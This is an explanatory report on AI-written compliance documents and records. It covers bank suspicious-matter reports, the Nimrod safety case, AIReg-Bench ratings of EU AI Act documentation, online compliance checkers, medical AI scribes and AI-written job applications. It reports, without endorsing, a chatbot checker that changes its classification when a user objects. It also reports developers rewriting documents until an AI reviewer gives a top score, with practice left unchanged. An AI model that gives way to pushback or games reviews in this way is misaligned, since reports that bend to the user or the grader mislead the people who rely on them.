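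Katie Miller, AUSTRAC's deputy chief executive, said the agency did not want a flood of low-quality reports full of data but with little intelligence value. She warned that banks might be filing large volumes just to avoid penalties. Takáts predicted this behaviour from cheaper reports, but Miller's warning does not measure it. The Decoder gives no figures on how many reports AI had written or how they compared with those people wrote.

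AUSTRAC has since sought to reduce the volume. Its *Cost to small business* (2026), a briefing for a February parliamentary hearing, describes an offer to ministers to cut the number of reports that "contribute little to overall intelligence outcomes". It also lists a proposal to improve how businesses file reports in bulk.

AI could also help the agency handle the volume of reports. In a 2026 speech, AUSTRAC's chief executive, Brendan Thomas, said the agency uses large language models to analyse the reports and find patterns across them. Its guidance now tells businesses to write for both analysts and software. For instance, it asks them not to write in capital letters, which are harder for analysts to read and can stop software from recognising names.

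In the invented example, software that could reliably separate the 200 strong reports from the 1,800 mild ones would bring the agency back to 50 cases. But a language model can write two polished pages about a mild suspicion as easily as about a strong one, while a person who had to write each report might not have bothered with the mild one. If banks write with AI, the agency gains from reading with AI only if the reports contain enough for its software to tell strong suspicions from mild ones.

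### Businesses that never report

Only months after the warning about too many reports, AUSTRAC complained of too few. In a letter to the wealth management sector, which includes financial advisers and trustees of investment funds, AUSTRAC said 98% of businesses had filed no reports in 2025. Three businesses had filed nearly two-thirds of the sector's reports. In an earlier compliance survey, 92% had claimed to have no high-risk customers.

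Those figures are alarming, but they don't prove that 98% of the businesses broke the rules. Suppose an adviser has 100 clients, and one client in 1,000 does something suspicious each year. About 90% of such advisers would have nothing to report in a given year. To judge whether a business should have reported something, an inspector would need to know how many clients it has and check some of their files for warning signs it ignored. But AUSTRAC found in its supervisory work that the sector was vulnerable to fraud using stolen identities, which makes the claims of no high-risk customers harder to believe.

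Foreign banks' branches in Australia raise a similar concern. AUSTRAC found that many of them had an entrenched view of themselves as low-risk. Yet the 50 branches moved A$2.5 trillion in and out of the country in a year, according to IT Brief Australia. It quotes Thomas as saying, "Low reporting doesn't mean low risk". He wanted more branches to report, and more reports overall.

AUSTRAC's requests are compatible, because a large bank can file too many reports while a financial adviser files too few. But a change that applies to everyone would help with one problem and worsen the other. Higher fines might make advisers report more, but would also give large banks another reason to file defensively. A fee for each report would give banks a reason to file less, but might also discourage advisers from reporting.

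Targeted pressure avoids some of this. According to Thomas, after AUSTRAC criticised non-bank lenders, their reports rose by close to 12%, from about 8,500 to almost 9,500 over the same part of the year. The number of lenders filing reports rose by more than 20%, so the average filer submitted fewer. This suggests that much of the increase came from lenders that had not filed before. Thomas gave no figures on whether the new reports were useful, and many lenders still file none.

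An agency can't tell from the number of reports alone whether it is getting too many or too few. It also needs to know how many reports lead to something useful and how much laundering goes unreported. Unreported laundering is hard to measure, but police sometimes discover laundering while investigating other crimes or learn of it from confessions. For each of those cases, the agency could check whether a bank had already filed a report and whether anyone had read it in time. Where laws require AI developers to report safety incidents, regulators could run the same check on incidents that came to light in other ways.

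## Can a safety document be thorough and still not make anything safer?

A safety document can cover every point a regulator asks for without making anything safer. The people doing the dangerous work may ignore it, or it may not address the main danger. The best-documented example is a British military aircraft whose "safe" rating hid a known fire risk. It is hard to say how common such failures are, because researchers have rarely measured whether safety documents work. Even a cheap AI model can now write compliance documents that legal experts find plausible.

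### Two ways a procedure can fail

Suppose a factory requires staff to check its fire extinguishers every month and sign a form. Staff may sign without checking. Or they may check every extinguisher carefully, but the extinguishers contain water and the most likely fire is an electrical one, on which water is dangerous to use. In both cases the forms are complete and the factory is no safer.

Both are examples of decoupling, because the official procedure no longer matches the real result. English social workers broke the procedure when they logged unfinished assessments as complete. Construction companies that judge the risk of serious injury by their total injury rate may be following their procedure faithfully, but a site with few cut fingers can still have an unsafe crane. The evidence doesn't support this method, according to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness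 of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a research summary from Australia's professional body for safety specialists.

An auditor who compares the work with the procedure will catch staff who sign without checking, but not a procedure that is wrong for the danger. In practice auditors may miss both. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) quotes a former railway inspector who complained to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors chased paper trails instead of checking what happened on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

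Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, suggest why organisations keep such procedures. They distinguish "safety work", activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the "safety of work", the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance, though it may also prevent injuries. A company has to convince regulators, customers and its own staff that it takes safety seriously, and it can show them a signed form more easily than it can show that it prevented an accident. This argument is theoretical, so we can't infer from it what share of safety paperwork is useless.

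### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. A military board of inquiry concluded that leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe in the lower fuselage. The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

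The Nimrod already had a safety case, which was supposed to identify dangers like this one. It took nearly four years to produce, from 2001 to 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to the extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. They produced a large amount of paper to show that the aircraft was safe.

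According to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case "open" and 30% "unclassified". One of these was Hazard H73, the risk of a fire starting at the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team later reviewed the remaining hazards and rated H73 "tolerable". The safety case also did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in that part of the aircraft.

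The records therefore contained a trace of the danger about two years before the crash, early enough for someone to act. Several things stopped that from happening:

- The ministry's team did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them.
- Hardly anyone at the Nimrods' base knew that the safety case existed, so the crews and engineers who knew the aircraft best could not object to it.
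- Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.
- A hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while work on the safety case was still going on, but the warning did not lead the ministry's team to take H73 seriously.

Haddon-Cave lists length first among a dozen faults he found in military safety cases. He says consultants often padded them to justify their invoices, and that many gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. But length explains only part of the Nimrod failure, because a shorter safety case might have passed just as easily if the same people had not read it. Someone who opened the reports just to count the unresolved hazards would probably have seen that the work was unfinished.

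Outsourcing is also only part of the explanation, because doing the work in-house doesn't help if the staff already believe they know the answer. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "entirely outsourced", but the executive summary shows that the ministry's own team did the last phase and gave H73 the wrong rating.

This was mainly a failure to follow the procedure. Regulations required a safety case to identify, assess and reduce dangers that could destroy an aircraft, and nobody did this properly for H73. But there was a document, an adviser and a set of signatures, so an auditor who checked only for those would have passed the safety case.

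QinetiQ said it would learn from the report. BAE Systems responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE had a point, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it, and they could identify only a probable source of the fuel. But the criticism of the safety case is based on its paperwork, so it holds whatever caused the fire. The uncertainty matters more for Haddon-Cave's further claim that a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft.

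### How safety clutter builds up

Useless safety paperwork can accumulate for years without an accident to expose it. Rae and colleagues named this problem in a 2018 paper, *Safety clutter*. A position paper from RMIT, an Australian university, quotes their definition of clutter as the build-up of procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make operational work safer. The researchers' notes for a podcast episode, *What is safety clutter*, list duplicated tasks, tasks that organisations apply too generally and tasks with a symbolic purpose.

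According to AIHS, construction companies find it easy to add requirements, particularly after an accident, and hard to remove them. They also tend to apply a new requirement far beyond the work that led to it. Suppose a company has 40 sites, five of which use cranes, and a load falls from one of the cranes. If the company then requires every site to complete a 15-minute lifting form each day, the 35 sites without cranes will together spend almost nine hours a day filling in forms about a danger they don't have.

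Requirements can also outlast their purpose. One safety coordinator told the construction researchers that a generic policy "is still there, but it does not match what we actually do now". Staff who have to work around an outdated rule, even with good reason, may get used to treating rules as optional, including the ones that matter.

This is the same imbalance between adding and deleting that lengthened medical notes. The pressure to add is stronger after an accident, when a new form shows that a manager has done something. Myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* quotes a speaker who says organisations also don't demand evidence before they add a safety activity. The speaker also warns that attempts to simplify tend to produce rules that are too general, which adds more clutter. Myosh sells safety software, so it benefits if readers believe they have a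 problem.

It is hard to prove that a particular document is clutter. An evacuation plan that nobody has used in 20 years may look useless until there is a fire. RMIT cites Dekker's argument that in many settings safety has not improved in line with the growth in procedures. That is a reason to be suspicious of the extra procedures, but safety might have got worse without them, for example if the work itself had become more dangerous.

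### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly, and recommended that the ministry keep them in a shorter form under the name "risk cases". In an earlier speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), he borrowed a line from Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry: a safety case should be an aid to thinking, not an end in itself.

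Supporters of safety cases argue that they force people to make their reasoning explicit. An engineer filling in a checklist can just tick "fire risk assessed", but in a safety case the engineer has to explain why fuel can't reach the hot pipe and point to evidence. If there isn't a good explanation, the engineer may notice while writing, and if not, a reader has a specific claim to challenge.

A safety document could plausibly be thorough without making anything safer, but the evidence is thin. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor", although they work at the University of York, where much of the method originated. They report that the main study of effectiveness relied on interviews and earlier publications, few of which contained systematic data. They describe accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

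Offshore oil is often cited as a success for safety cases. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, writes that major accidents kept happening in the North Sea until safety cases became compulsory there, and then stopped. But equipment, training and management may have changed over the same period. Major accidents are also rare enough that a quiet period could be luck. If they happen at random, once every ten years on average, there is a 37% chance of none in a given ten years and a 14% chance of none in twenty, without any improvement in safety.

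*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave's view that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod, and treats this as evidence that safety cases are crucial. However, this is one investigator's judgement about something that did not happen. A careful inspection of the fuel system might have found the same fault without any safety case.

Critics also think the format can do harm. Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Habli and colleagues consider this a credible objection. Haddon-Cave saw a similar danger in goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim such as "the aircraft is safe" into smaller claims, each linked to evidence. He had seen diagrams several yards long and warned that their complexity was falsely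 reassuring.

Habli and colleagues want to know whether safety cases do better than alternatives such as detailed technical standards, and how. They argue that asking whether safety cases work is not enough, because any serious safety activity will probably have some effect, even if it only takes money from another. A small experiment could at least test the effect on readers. Researchers could give one group of engineers a safety case and another a plain report on the same system, plant the same flaw in both, and count how many people in each group find it. This would not measure any benefit from writing the safety case.

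### When AI writes the argument

If writing a safety case is useful because it makes engineers think, asking an AI model to write it could produce the document without that benefit. Habli and colleagues raise this possibility about automation in general. The manual work in safety cases, which researchers often treat as a weakness, may lead engineers to understand their system better, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

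An AI model is also limited to the information people give it. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases for old aircraft described them as designed and ignored how they had aged. A model working from the original drawings could produce a better-written safety case with the same mistake. If the main benefit comes from readers who challenge the argument, AI may do less damage, as long as the claims are true and somebody still challenges them. AI could also help challenge them. Software can easily list every hazard still marked "open", which might have exposed the gap in the Nimrod safety case in minutes.

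The best evidence on how convincing AI-written documents are comes from *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), which studied the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies have good reason to automate this work, since by some estimates checking one system against the Act takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500.

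The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap OpenAI model, to invent AI systems for eight uses, including credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. The model then wrote 120 excerpts of documentation, each about one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards breaking the law in some way.

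Six people with legal training, from students to qualified lawyers, reviewed the excerpts, with three people reviewing each one. They rated how likely it was that a large company in Europe would give such a document to its assessors. The median rating was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, meaning a high probability. This is good evidence that a cheap model can write documentation that looks right. It took some effort, because shorter prompts had produced obvious and unrealistic violations. The reviewers had no real documents to compare with the invented ones, because companies rarely publish them.

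The reviewers also rated how likely each system was to comply with the law. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.651 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For one credit-scoring excerpt, two reviewers gave the top rating and the third gave the lowest. Much of the disagreement came from two reviewers, one consistently strict and the other consistently lenient.

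Ten AI models then rated the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each rating with the middle one of the three expert ratings. The table shows four of the models. The agreement score again runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones.

| Model | Agreement with experts | Average difference from experts, in points |
|---|---|---|
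| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.23 lower |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.07 lower |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.46 higher |
| o3-mini | 0.624 | 0.74 higher |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings were within one point of the experts' on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest model, o3-mini, rated 54% of them too generously and 2% too strictly. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less generous, but its ratings matched the experts' less well overall. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

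The best models' agreement scores look higher than the experts' own, but the models' scores measure agreement with the median of three reviewers' ratings, while the experts' scores measure agreement with a single reviewer. The median is easier to match because it is less affected by any one reviewer's quirks, so these results don't show that the models judge compliance better than a lawyer.

More importantly, none of the documents described a real system. The experts and the models could judge whether a described safeguard would satisfy the law, but not whether anyone had built it. An AI reviewer could therefore help find a procedure that is inadequate on paper, but it can't tell from the document alone whether staff follow it.

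Marino and colleagues warn that developers could rewrite their documents to get a better rating from an AI reviewer. For example, a company whose hiring software gets a 2 for human oversight could train its recruiters to question the software's rankings and give them time to do so. Or it could ask a model to revise the oversight section until the AI reviewer gives it a 5, which takes minutes and doesn't change the recruiters' work. To catch this, a reviewer would need evidence from outside the document, such as a record of how often recruiters overrule the software.

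### Automated checkers for the EU AI Act

Many companies try free online compliance checkers before they pay a lawyer. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 of them. They invented six cases, from an email spam filter to emotion recognition at work, and entered each into the eight checkers that use questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. The two checkers that use AI were not among the eight, so the reports show what fixed rules produce, not what current AI models could write.

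The checkers were better at telling users which legal category they fell into than at examining how they complied. Ten of the 12 covered banned uses and the definition of high-risk systems. Only four or five covered each of the duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A few multiple-choice questions can establish that a tool screens job applicants, but not whether anyone supervises it properly. Some of the checkers are meant only to classify systems, so it would be unfair to fault them for leaving out the duties.

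Longer reports were not reliably more complete. One checker's reports averaged 1,023 words and contained four of the eight kinds of content the researchers looked for, while another's averaged about 120 words and contained seven. The longer reports did not establish whether the user was the system's provider or a company using it, although the two have different duties. Their extra length did add some content, since that checker was the only questionnaire to cover risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

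The reports also gave users little to act on. About 65% of sentences in an average report contained a hedging word such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is justified, since a checker can't know every relevant fact, but the reports often didn't identify which missing fact would settle the question. Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 gave no practical instruction. That count includes sentences that only state a legal duty. If those are counted as useful, the share falls from 76% to 15%.

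None of the 12 checkers tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. A company can therefore get a reassuring report by misunderstanding a question, or by choosing answers that will produce one. In one conversation, a chatbot checker wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The second answer was right, but a checker that changes its answers when users object could also drop a correct answer that the user dislikes.

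Tao and colleagues warn that these tools may create a "false sense of compliance". They inferred this from the quality of the reports and did not track what users did with them. A company might file the report and do nothing more, as the Nimrod team did with H73, or it might take the report to a lawyer and end up with better safeguards than it would otherwise have had.

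## Does AI that writes the records reduce the work, and for whom?

AI scribes usually save doctors between a few seconds and about two minutes of writing per visit, and doctors who use them report less exhaustion. Whether readers benefit is much less certain. Most studies find that notes get longer, the evidence on quality is mixed, and doctors with scribes bill slightly more. The best data on readers come from an online job market, where applications became longer, more numerous and less useful to employers after ChatGPT appeared.

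### How much time doctors save

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* compared two AI scribes, Nabla and Microsoft's DAX Copilot, with usual practice. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, doctors using Nabla spent an average of 3 minutes 49 seconds per note, down 41 seconds from 4 minutes 30 seconds. The average also fell by 18 seconds among doctors without a scribe, so Nabla probably saved about 23 seconds per note, or about eight minutes over a day of 20 visits.

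DAX showed no clear gain. Its users cut their time by 1.7% relative to the comparison group, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 9.4% saving to a 5.9% increase. That is too uncertain to call the product useless, and the emergency doctors in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, who saved time during their shifts, also used DAX.

Doctors in the trial used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If Nabla had no effect on notes for the other visits, an average saving of 23 seconds across all visits would mean about 78 seconds for each visit in which doctors used it. But they probably chose visits that suited it, so they might save less time per visit if they used it for every patient.

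A second randomised trial found a larger effect. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* describes a 24-week trial of 66 clinicians in two American states. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which all the clinicians eventually got the scribe but started at randomly assigned times, so those still waiting served as the comparison. Clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day (0.36 hours) on notes with the scribe. Their work outside normal hours fell by half an hour a day, but this result was no longer distinguishable from chance once the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of daily figures.

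*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues in April 2026, is the largest study, but it was not randomised. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received an AI scribe. Clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments than those without one, a reduction of about 10%. They also saw 0.49 more patients a week. Their after-hours work did not change significantly.

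In the raw averages, adopters' documentation time fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours per eight scheduled hours, while their colleagues' time rose from 2.55 to 2.66. The colleagues' increase therefore accounts for about half of the difference between the two groups' changes. Weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others, so the "additional" visits were mostly a smaller decline. These averages are rough because the "after" period started when the first clinician in each organisation got a scribe, when many adopters were still waiting for theirs.

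Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved more time, about 27 minutes, but only a third of adopters were known to use it that often. These frequent users may also have been the people it suited best. At four of the five health systems, clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe.

*Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* compared AI scribe users at the University of Chicago with similar non-users. The users spent 15.9% less time on notes, or 1.8 minutes less per appointment, but their after-hours documentation and number of visits did not change.

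These results are evidence against the claim that AI must increase the time writers spend on records. Two randomised trials and several large comparisons found savings, and none found a clear overall increase. But the savings are small enough that other work can easily fill the time. In the five health systems, total time in the EHR fell by 13 minutes, slightly less than the fall in documentation time. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time checking documents, answering messages or dealing with test results, although they didn't measure this.

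### Why doctors feel better than the clock suggests

UCLA Health reports that burnout scores in the Los Angeles trial improved by about 7% with either product, relative to the comparison group, even though DAX users had not clearly saved any time. In the two-state trial, scores for exhaustion and disengagement from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Clinicians' sense of professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, too little for the researchers to count as meaningful.

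HealthDay (2026) quotes Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on the five-system study, as saying that the modest time savings are "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". Burnout may also fall because talking to a patient is less tiring when the doctor doesn't have to type or remember everything for later. Doctors in Los Angeles reported that the scribes helped them engage with patients. But everyone in the trials knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the improvement may reflect their hopes for a new tool.

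A doctor who goes home at the same hour but less worn out has still gained something, though a hospital can't tell from that gain how much working time it has freed.

### Longer notes for the next reader

Several studies found the same split between writer and reader as the Dutch trial of family doctors. In *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*, time spent on notes fell by 0.91 minutes per appointment, while progress notes grew by 259 characters. At 240 words a minute, the extra text takes about 11 seconds to read, so five full readings would cancel the writer's saving, though many outpatient notes may never be read that often.

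*Ambient Listening in Clinical Practice* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also found that clinicians at a Californian health system spent less time on notes and that the notes got longer, particularly in the first month. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* reviews a study of dermatologists in which notes grew by 30 to 50 words while the part the doctors wrote themselves shrank by nearly half.

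The main exception is the emergency department, where notes were shorter with a scribe. Doctors chose when to use the scribe, and used it more often for younger and less urgent patients. The researchers adjusted for age, urgency and several other differences, but simpler cases could still explain some of the remaining difference in length.

Longer notes might be easier to bear if they were clearer. Li, Zhou and Blackley (2026) compared 6,026 outpatient notes from before and after Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, introduced two AI scribes. The patient history section became longer, with longer sentences and clauses, but it also became less ambiguous and its sentences connected better. The assessment and plan changed much less. These are measurements of language, so they don't show whether colleagues found the important facts faster or slower.

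Doctors who check an AI-written draft don't always shorten it. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors reviewed drafts for 248 patients and added about eight words for every one they deleted. The median draft gained 50 words and lost none. The drafts may have left out a lot, but the pattern also fits the tendency to add to a record without removing anything.

### How good the notes are

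Doctors in the Los Angeles trial reported that both products "occasionally" produced clinically significant inaccuracies, most commonly omissions and wrong pronouns. An omission is harder to catch than a wrong statement because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. To notice one, the doctor has to remember what the patient said, which is part of the work a scribe is supposed to remove.

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a stricter comparison by researchers from the Veterans Health Administration. They gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and asked each to write notes. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was largest for a patient with acute back pain, where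 clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI tools 20.3, according to The Hospitalist.

The test was difficult for the AI scribes. NEJM Clinician notes that two of the recordings included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another both people wore masks. Real clinics have these problems too, but a doctor who was in the room usually corrects the draft. The test also favoured the humans, who could work from a recording instead of from memory at the end of a busy clinic. The results are good evidence that a scribe's unedited draft needs checking, but weaker evidence about the notes that end up in patients' files.

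*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a different result from ordinary practice. Raters compared a clinician's note and an AI-generated note for each of 18 appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.06 points out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate, scoring 4.67 out of 5 for accuracy against 4.83. With only 18 pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be chance. If it is real, readers could trust the less accurate notes more because they are better organised.

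Many of these studies used quality scales that give more points for thoroughness, so a longer note can score higher without being quicker to use. The tools also change quickly. All the studies tested products from 2026 or earlier, and a newer scribe might leave out less.

### Higher bills and the insurers' response

A fuller note can support a higher bill. American payers measure services in relative value units, with more units for more complicated work. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare rates. Part of the increase came from seeing 0.8 more patients a week, but they also billed slightly more for each visit. Insurers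 did not refuse a larger share of their claims.

In the five-system study, the increase was smaller, at $167 a month per clinician, or about $2,000 a year. Neither study can separate exaggerated bills from accurate ones. A busy doctor who treats diabetes, high blood pressure and a sore knee may document only the knee. If the scribe records all three, the bill goes up and the record becomes more accurate.

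Larger claims about billing rest on weaker evidence. HLTH (2026) describes an analysis by the data company Trilliant Health of six health systems that publicly adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. But these scribes spread mainly from 2023, and the 2021 billing reform fell in the same period. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI Enabled Scribing* also reports that bills moved to higher levels in every outpatient setting between 2018 and 2023; scribes can't have caused most of that shift.

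Insurers are likely to respond in ways that add documentation. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, warn of a "coding arms race". They report that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many high-level claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports them. A clinic with an AI scribe can respond by documenting even more, while a clinic without one has to do so by hand or accept less money. This is the clearest example so far of how easier writing could lead insurers to ask for more documentation, although Cigna may have acted because bills had been rising for years.

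TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports an estimate from Blue Health Intelligence, an insurance data company, that more aggressive practices enabled by AI account for about $2.3 billion in extra spending. Insurers benefit from a high estimate, and vendors benefit from calling the same money revenue that doctors had failed to claim.

An AI scribe gives auditors a recording of the visit, which they lacked before. Dai and colleagues recommend comparing a random sample of recordings with the signed notes. An auditor could check whether the doctor really discussed the diabetes listed in the note. With a typed note alone, the auditor can usually check only whether the bill matches the note. Comparing recordings works only if the clinic keeps them long enough, and they contain very private conversations.

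### When effort was part of the message

A piece of writing can inform a reader through both its contents and the effort it took. The economist Michael Spence set out this signalling argument in 1973. Suppose a tailored job application is worth $2 to a programmer because it improves their chance of being hired. A skilled programmer understands the job quickly and can write the application with $1 worth of effort. A weaker programmer would need $4 worth, so doesn't write one. The employer can identify the skilled programmer by the tailored application, even if nothing in it is useful for the job.

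The signal works as long as the application costs the skilled worker less than it is worth and the weaker worker more than it is worth. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents for both workers, both will apply. Their applications will read better than before, but the employer can no longer use them to tell the two workers apart.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024. They had an AI model score how well each application fitted the job, using nine questions, such as whether the worker had understood the task. They counted questions about tailoring double, and set those scores to zero if the worker had copied nearly all the text from another application.

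The platform's logs also recorded when each worker opened a job post and when they applied. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application tailored it more, and this held even among applications by the same worker. Workers who sent more tailored applications were also more likely to finish the job well, so employers had good reason to reward tailoring.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
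|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Median words per application | 79 | 104 |
| Average minutes from opening the job to applying | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Average applications an employer considered | 12 | 17 |
| Value to employers of a more tailored application | $25.67 | $14.85 |

The last row shows how much a worker would have to lower their price to improve their chances as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in the tailoring score would. That amount fell by 42%. In the later period, tailoring no longer predicted success in the job. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored, perhaps because the workers had edited the AI's draft.

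Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of the total work. The applications for one job contained about 2,600 words before ChatGPT and 6,900 afterwards, so an employer who wanted to read them all had 2.7 times as much to read. Employers considered more applications than before, but a smaller share of the total. The combined time workers spent applying for each job also rose, from about 43 minutes to 68, although each application took a quarter less time.

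If AI had caused all of this growth, it would be a case of backfire, since total writing time went up after writing became easier. But more people were looking for work on the platform, and the later sample had fewer jobs. An application's chance of success fell by more than half, which gave workers another reason to apply for more jobs.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The real market had not reached that point, because employers still placed some value on tailoring. In the simulation, skilled workers lost the most, while employers lost little because the less able workers they hired also charged less.

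A second study of the same platform found that tailored applications became a weaker signal to employers, but it found no damage to hiring overall. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than five million applications from around April 2023, when Freelancer.com introduced its AI writing tool. The link between a tailored application and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so workers who still wrote their own applications also got less credit for the effort.

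Employers relied more on workers' past records instead. The link between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply grew 22% stronger, which probably makes it harder for newcomers to get started. But Cui and colleagues found no change in how many workers employers hired, what they paid or how many jobs workers completed. Their data end five months after the tool arrived, so slower effects may not show up.

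AI need not weaken a signal. The economist Bo Cowgill, whose work is presented in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* on the podcast Empiricrafting, concludes that the effect depends on the conditions. If skilled people get much better results from AI than others do, their writing could stand out more than before. On Freelancer.com the opposite happened, as the people who had written the least tailored applications gained the most from the tool. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that AI helped weaker applicants most. Their better letters did not win more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight.

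In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that employers could hire someone for the first 10% of a job and see how it goes. The employer would then judge the person's work instead of a description of it. This costs more than reading a letter, so it makes sense mainly for larger jobs.

### What the signal is worth in other records

The signalling argument applies less strongly to medical notes than to job applications. A doctor reading a colleague's note usually wants to know about the patient, not how hard the colleague worked, so a correct blood pressure reading is equally useful whether a person or a machine entered it.

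But effort can still show a reader what the writer thought was important. A doctor who types three sentences about a mild headache is probably worried about it, while an AI scribe may write three sentences because the patient talked about it for a while. The AI's note can be fully accurate and still give the next doctor less idea of where to look. An AI-written bank report on a weak suspicion has the same problem.

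Each complaint to a regulator takes up an official's time. Kingsley Napley's *Growing Risks for Regulators in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a rise in complaints, many of them longer and full of irrelevant legal material. The law firm investigates cases for British professional regulators, so it has direct experience, but it calls the evidence anecdotal and says formal figures for the recent period are not yet available. Ombudsmen, who also take complaints from the public, could face the same pressure.

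When AI makes complaints easier to write, some of the additional ones may be serious. The effort of writing a formal complaint used to discourage people with trivial grievances, but also people with serious ones who lacked the confidence, time or English to write it. A dental regulator can't act on an injury that nobody reports. The extra reading is worthwhile if AI mainly helps people with serious grievances, but serious cases will wait longer if it mainly turns small annoyances into ten-page legal arguments.

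Kingsley Napley suggests a word limit for the first submission, with officials asking for more detail where they need it. This would reduce the reading for each complaint but not the number of complaints. Regulators could also raise the threshold for opening an investigation, though someone would still have to sort the complaints first. The firm expects regulators to need AI for sorting and summarising, which helps only if the software picks out the one serious allegation in a badly written complaint.

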